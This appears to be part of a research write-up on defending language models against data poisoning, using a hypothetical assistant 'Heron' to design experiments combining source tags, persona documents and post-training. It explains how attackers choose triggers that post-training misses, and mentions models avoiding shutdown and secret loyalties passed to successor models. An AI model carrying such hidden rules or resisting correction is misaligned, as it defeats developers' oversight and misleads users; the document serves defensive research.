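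Safety training data should cover the specific behavior the developer is worried about. Tice's models had plenty of practice refusing toxic requests but little practice turning down a chance to avoid shutdown, and the ordinary model still made misaligned choices at a high rate after post-training. A developer worried about planted claims that Heron deceives its users would need conversations in which deception is tempting. If the developer has also added accurate descriptions of Heron, conversations consistent with them would help prevent the losses that Tice's positive models suffered.

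Post-training might override the poison if the trigger is ordinary, meaning that it occurs naturally in users' requests. A developer who builds the post-training set from real use will include such a trigger in proportion to how often it comes up. Ordinary triggers worked best in Hu's experiments, and they are the only kind that broad coverage can include by chance. But the set may contain few examples. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the trigger, a set of 2.15 million conversations would contain about 20. Nobody has measured how many correct examples it takes to undo a planted rule. The trigger generalized to new paths, so a few corrected examples might generalize too, but this is a guess.

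Even when the trigger comes up, RL penalizes the attacker's command only if the model produces it in some attempt and the score counts against it. The attack succeeded in 0.07% of attempts in Hu's run with 2,500 documents. At that rate, the chance that the command appears at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9993¹⁶, or about 1.1%. At the 50.9% rate, it would appear almost at once, but a program that checks only whether the task got done could approve an answer that does the task and also runs the command. The developer would have to score the agent's other actions too, and similarly mark down an answer that gives a correct distance in the wrong unit.

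An attacker who knows the post-training recipe can choose a situation it leaves out. Open developers publish their post-training data, so an attacker can search it for subjects that never appear. Even without that access, the attacker can safely guess that few training conversations combine two unusual conditions. The attacker can also choose a behavior that post-training rewards. If human raters or scoring models favor confident, specific recommendations, a poison stating that Heron always names a particular yacht builder would push in the same direction as the training. Berglund and colleagues' experiment with the German bonus shows how effective a poison can be when training also rewards the behavior it describes.

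When the developer doesn't know the trigger, nothing in SFT, DPO or RL reliably removes the rule. Training against a guessed trigger corrects the model's behavior on that trigger and similar ones, so a developer who tests only those cases will find no problem even though the real rule remains. Continuing ordinary training may not remove the rule either. In Hu's largest model, the rule was no weaker at the end of RL than after SFT.

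Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control an agent's final actions than to rely on its training. They recommend running agents with few permissions in an isolated environment, restricting them to approved commands, asking a person to confirm risky ones, and screening each command before it runs. These checks work whatever the trigger is, because the attacker's command has to run. They would not stop a planted opinion or habit of speech, which does its harm in an answer that looks normal.

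## Combining the defenses and testing them under attack

Source tags, accurate descriptions and post-training act at different points in training, so a developer can use all three in one run. However, they can interfere with one another, and no one appears to have published an experiment that combines them on data containing planted descriptions.

### One run with all three

For Heron, the run would go like this:

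1. The developer tags every web page by its site, gives unreviewed sites the low-trust tag, and masks the tags from the loss.
2. It puts the trusted tag in front of its own documents about Heron, spreads some of them through pretraining and adds more in midtraining.
3. It fills the untagged part of the training data only from trusted sources, including some of the documents about Heron.
4. It starts post-training conversations with the trusted tag. The conversations put Heron in the situations that the documents describe, and Heron gives the same answers for the same reasons.
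5. Its servers put the trusted tag in front of every user's conversation and strip tags from incoming text.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested something close to steps 2 and 4, without any poison. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of their pretraining documents that judged each passage against a written constitution. They put a marker before every comment and left the marker out of the loss. In post-training, they used the same marker and 300,000 conversations with answers rewritten to fit the constitution.

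Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The model that read the comments from the start of training chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. This reduction appeared only when the post-training answers matched the persona in the comments. Using the same marker in both stages made little difference, which suggests that developers should focus more on matching the content of post-training to the persona than on matching the marker.

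The team also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. Pretraining text can therefore shape behavior that post-training doesn't cover, though the effect is much weaker than when post-training covers it too.

Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in training worked nearly as well as documents spread throughout it. In Minder's larger models, however, comments added only in midtraining didn't improve choices in the dilemmas, although they did make the models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Tice's documents resembled the test questions more closely, which may explain the difference. Until someone settles this, adding documents both early and late is safer.

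The table shows which combinations researchers have tested.

| Combination | Published test |
|---|---|
| Persona text after a marker, then matched post-training with the same marker | Minder and colleagues, no poison |
| Warning tags on unsafe text, plus curated safe text | Maini and colleagues, no descriptive poison |
| Persona documents under a trusted source tag | None found; a proposal |
| Untagged phase drawn only from trusted sources | None found; a proposal |
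| Post-training under a trusted source tag | None found; a proposal |
| All three defenses against a planted description | None found; a proposal |

### Where the parts interfere

The untagged phase can undo the separation the tags created, even if the developer fills it with trusted text, because the model may still carry over a claim it learned earlier from a forum. A developer would have to test the model just before and just after this phase to find out whether this happens.

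Post-training only under the tag creates a different problem. When Minder and colleagues tested their finished models with a different format for the assistant marker, the models lost most of their resistance to jailbreaks, although their choices in the dilemmas barely changed. If Heron's training in refusing harmful requests always includes the trusted tag, a server that omits the tag could expose users to a much less careful model. Including some untagged conversations in post-training should reduce this risk. Similar conversations helped confine false beliefs in the prefix experiments of Sutradhar and Roger.

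Tags may also act as triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing or standardizing features that identify a source before mixing data, so that a model can't link a hidden trait to those features. Source labeling adds such features. If it works, the model learns to associate one tag with nautical miles and another with kilometers, which amounts to a backdoor. A developer may still prefer labeling because it knows the tags and can test the model under each one, whereas it doesn't know a trigger that an attacker chose.

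The tags on the persona documents matter for the same reason. If all of the documents carry the trusted tag, nothing contradicts the forum's claim under the low-trust tag, and a user who pastes in a forum thread may bring the claim back. The developer could also put some of its documents under the low-trust tag, which is easy if it publishes them on ordinary websites. This would help only against general poisons.

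Protection from one stage of training may not last through the next. Minder's team tested the model released by Maini and colleagues, which was trained with a combination of tags and curated text. It resisted jailbreaks well but refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. When the team applied its own post-training to the underlying base model, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, but jailbreaks succeeded more often.

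### The runs to compare

A test of the combined defense needs at least seven finished models:

| Model | Poison | Source tags | Persona documents | Matched post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | No | No | No |
| Undefended | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tags alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Documents alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Post-training alone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
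| All three, clean | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every model gets ordinary post-training. In matched post-training, the developer also adds conversations covering the same situations as the persona documents. The last model shows how much the defenses reduce ability when there is no poison. The undefended model and the one with matched post-training can share a base model, so the seven models need only six base models.

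The poison should vary in four ways. It can be general or conditional, come in three doses, be spread randomly throughout pretraining or added all at once in midtraining, and come from an attacker who knows the defense or one who doesn't. That makes 24 combinations. Four of the six base models contain poison, so a full design would need 96 poisoned base models and two clean ones. Training each with three random seeds would bring the total to 294 models.

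A tester can train fewer models by planting several poisons in each. Clarke and colleagues found that a single model could learn five backdoors at once, each with its own trigger name and language. The tester could similarly plant six harmless claims about Heron, three general and three conditional, with a different dose for each claim within a group. This reduces the total to 54 base models. Some claims are easier to plant than others, so the tester should rotate the doses among the claims from seed to seed. A few runs with a single poison would show whether the claims affect one another.

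The three doses could be 250 documents, 5,000 documents and the roughly 500,000 that Hu and colleagues used in their main experiments. The largest dose would show whether the poison can work at all in a model of the chosen size. The midtraining runs would also test whether a planted rule persists differently when a developer adds a midtraining stage, which Hu's team leaves open.

### An attacker who adapts

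The tester can simulate an attacker who knows all three defenses by planting claims on trusted sites, choosing a habit that no document mentions, and tying that habit to a combination of conditions that post-training never includes. The tester must also train the undefended model on the same poison. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the defense failed or the new poison was stronger.

In its note on catastrophic data poisoning, the research organization Forethought proposes a contest between attackers and defenders. The defenders fix their methods, and the attackers try to get past them. If the attackers fail, they gain abilities in steps, such as inserting large amounts of data at any point, practicing against the fixed defense, or inspecting the model midway through training. Once an attack succeeds, the attackers fix their method and the defenders revise theirs. If the defenders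 still can't stop the attacks, they can use further measures, such as keeping details of their methods secret or tracking where all the data came from.

The defense should work against attacks it wasn't built for. After several rounds the defenders will have adapted to one attacking team's habits, so a final test should use poison from people who took no part in the earlier rounds. All of this poison can be tested without publishing it on the web, and the behaviors can be as harmless as a choice of units.

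### When to measure, and on what

The tester should measure each model at the end of pretraining, after midtraining, after the untagged phase, and after SFT, DPO and RL. Base models need separate prompts because they haven't been trained to use the chat format. For these models, the tester can start an ordinary document in which somebody asks Heron for a distance, then compare the probabilities of an answer in kilometers and one in nautical miles. At every later stage, the tester can ask the question in a chat and read the answer. The two methods can disagree, so the tester shouldn't compare one model's probabilities with another's answers.

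At each stage, the prompts should appear under the trusted tag, under the low-trust tag, with no tag, and inside a pasted forum page. Each prompt with the trigger needs a matching prompt without it. Hu's team placed its rare string inside a short block of text, such as a log excerpt, and made the matching prompt by replacing the string with a neutral identifier. The team also rejected test tasks that might cause the behavior without the string, and drew the test prompts from different subjects and styles than the poison.

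A few prompts should contain something that only resembles the trigger. In one of Clarke's experiments, the model gave misaligned answers to 15.7% of questions after the exact trigger and to about 10% after a similar prompt that it had never seen. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger could still have noticed that something was wrong.

The tester should then fine-tune each finished model on harmless data and repeat all the measurements. The published evidence on this step is inconsistent. The abstract that Tice and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum reports that harmless fine-tuning moved their models back toward their midtraining misalignment rates, but in the paper itself, the models stayed about where post-training had left them. When Minder's team fine-tuned its models on 60,000 chemistry lessons, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20%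 and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The tester should fine-tune with and without such a mixture, since developers may do either.

### How many prompts

Suppose a tester asks a defended Heron 1,000 questions that contain the trigger and gets no answers in nautical miles. If the true rate of such answers is p and the questions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. In general, getting no such answers to n questions puts the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 questions.

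A limit of 0.3% may not be low enough, because an attacker who gets 32 attempts against a model at that limit has about a 9% chance of at least one success. A model that shows the behavior in 0.1% of samples would pass the test, with zero hits in 1,000 samples, about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An attacker with 32 attempts against that model would have about a 3% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³²).

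Repeating the same prompts doesn't replace testing new ones. If a tester tries each of 1,000 prompts 32 times and never sees the behavior, the tester can conclude that fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts are vulnerable. The 32,000 answers don't justify the much lower limit that 32,000 independent prompts would, because the result still depends on which 1,000 prompts the tester chose.

These limits also apply only to the kind of prompt in the test. If one user in 100,000 mentions a boat, a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of including one that mentions a boat. Zero hits would therefore be almost no evidence of what Heron does when someone does mention one.

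### How many runs

Using more prompts can't correct for differences between training runs. Hu's three runs per condition differed only in the random seed, and the table shows how much their results differed after post-training when the rules were stated in prose.

| Model and trigger | Mean of three runs | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, ordinary trigger | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
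| 1.7 billion, ordinary trigger | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| 4 billion, ordinary trigger | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

If a developer tests a useless defense on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with one training run per condition, chance could make the defense look effective or harmful. If the undefended run happens to score 83.5% and the defended run 24.4%, the defense will seem to have reduced the attack by 71%. If the scores are reversed, it will seem to have more than tripled it. Testing each model on a million prompts would make either wrong result look more certain, because it would not reduce the variation between training runs.

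Three runs per condition may still be too few. Judging from the lowest, highest and mean values, the third run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored about 48%, so the standard deviation is about 30 points. With that much variation, a standard t-test would detect only differences of at least about 68 points with three runs per condition, or about 28 points with ten. These figures are rough because the standard deviation comes from only three values.

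Testers can reduce the variation in two ways. The first is to choose a setting where the undefended attack is strong and steady, such as the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger. Because scores near 100% can hide a partial improvement, testers should also report the success rate per attempt, which ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% in that model. The second is to pair the runs, giving the defended and undefended models the same seed and the same data in the same order. Minder's team did something similar for its filtered model, leaving the harmful documents in place and masking their loss so that every batch matched the ordinary run. Nobody has reported how much pairing would reduce the variation in a poisoning test.

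### What the test costs

The runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100-hours each (hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips). At that size and price, the 54 base models would take about 1.1 million hours and cost about $1.9 million. Hu's largest model took only about 1,700 hours to pretrain (4.5 days on 16 of the newer H200 chips), and post-training added about 100. The whole design at that size would take about 100,000 H200-hours. A university group could start with the undefended model, the tags and one placement of the poison.

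It takes less compute to train an existing model on the poison and the persona documents in a late stage. Tice's final stage was one billion tokens, compared with 550 billion before it. If compute is proportional to tokens, that stage takes about 36 H100-hours, and 54 such runs would take less than a tenth of the compute of one full run. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similarly low-compute method, which used LoRA to train a small set of weights added to an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents about compassion.

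The cheap version gives up several things:

- It can't test source tags properly unless the existing model trained with them, because a tag added at the end has no history across billions of documents.
- It can't show whether a poison that arrives early fades during the rest of pretraining.
- It may overstate or understate the effect of the added documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* points out that a model may remember best what it learns last, but also that mixing documents throughout pretraining could work better.
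- It may miss benefits that appear only with more training. The advantage of adding Minder's comments early rather than late was about 4 points on the moral dilemmas for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger model.

Late insertion is a fair test of poison that arrives in midtraining, so a developer can use it to reject weak defenses before paying for full runs on the rest.

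### Signs that a defense only seems to work

The most basic mistake is to test a defense against a poison that never worked. All five of Hu's runs with 250 documents failed to install the rule, so any defense tested there would look perfect. Testers should set a minimum effect for the poison in advance, for example that the undefended model must show the behavior at a rate at least 20 points higher than the clean model. They should not count a defense as successful when the poison falls below that minimum.

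A poison can also seem harmless because the tester left out the clean text it needs to work. Clarke and colleagues kept their training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The model never answered in German when every example was poisoned, but it did so 58.7% of the time after the trigger when 30% were.

Tests that share a format with the persona documents are another warning sign. Even Tice's held-out scenarios, which had no matching documents, used the two-choice format that the models had practiced in midtraining. Minder's team scored values by comparing the probabilities of written options, because its models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. A defense should also work in open conversation and, if Heron is an agent, in tasks with tools.

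Any pattern repeated throughout the training or test data can make a behavior depend on that pattern. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a forum post, gives fixed system prompts, formatting tokens and repeated phrases as examples and argues that they have distorted research on how fine-tuning generalizes. If every test of Heron begins with the same tag and instructions, good results may depend on that opening, so the tester should vary it.

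A model can also score well by failing to answer. If Heron declines to give distances, or can no longer calculate them, it will never use nautical miles. Testers should count refusals and wrong answers separately, and compare the defended models with the clean one on ordinary tasks.

Finally, the tester should check that the trigger appeared in the final inputs. An automated tool may have shortened the prompt, a filter may have removed the trigger, or the post-training conversations meant to correct the habit may never have included it. Counting the trigger's appearances takes minutes and distinguishes a rule that the defense removed from one that was never activated.

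### Research on triggers nobody knows

Forethought's proposals concern more dangerous attackers than someone who posts web pages. In a note it calls rough, Forethought considers foreign governments, employees of an AI company and misaligned AI systems that try to give a model a secret loyalty. It argues that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI can do AI research as well as human experts, because a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps build.

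An insider could forge a source tag or add untagged data, so source labeling depends on a tamper-proof record of all training data. Forethought's preferred plan is for companies to keep this kind of record. Its fallback plan, for companies that can't track their data, relies on testing the finished model. Forethought would put about 55% of research effort into the fallback and 40% into the preferred plan, because companies may need the fallback sooner.

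Two of Forethought's suggestions, which it presents as open questions, could become extra conditions in the test. In one, the developer trains several triggers of its own into the model, then trains them out again in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. In the other, the developer adds a master password that overrides all of its own triggers, then puts the password before every conversation in the hope that it overrides the attacker's trigger too. The trusted tag already sits in that position, so a developer could train it to serve as the password. If training doesn't completely remove the developer's triggers, they could remain as new weaknesses.

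In a fair test of either idea, the attackers should plant their rule before the defenders start and keep it secret until the end. If the rule still works, the fallback for an agent is to check its actions before they run.
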